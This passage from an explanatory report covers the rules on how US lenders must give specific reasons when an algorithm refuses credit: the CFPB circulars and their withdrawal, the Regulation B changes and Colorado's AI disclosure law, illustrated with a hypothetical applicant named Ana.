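The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The 2023 circular added that a lender may not just tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped should probably name the type of shop or give other details, since "purchasing history" would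 be too vague.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew while reviewing its guidance (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, July 2026) reported that the CFPB had issued a new Circular 2026-03 on the same subject. It is weak evidence that new guidance exists, because it is a column by the head of a mortgage risk company and its description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular.

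Lenders' basic duty doesn't depend on the answer, because the duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the 2023 circular itself stated that it imposed no legal requirements. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but its *Comment for 1002.9* still contains the same instructions on choosing and describing reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, and none of them concerns refusal reasons. But one affects what applicants can do with the reasons they get, because Regulation B no longer recognises claims of disparate impact, where a rule treats everyone alike on paper but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If Ana found out that counting accounts hurt women more than men, she would now have less chance of using that against the lender under ECOA.

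Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Ana could then find a wrong entry without any scores or counterfactuals, but if her file was correct, she would still need an explanation of how the lender used it.
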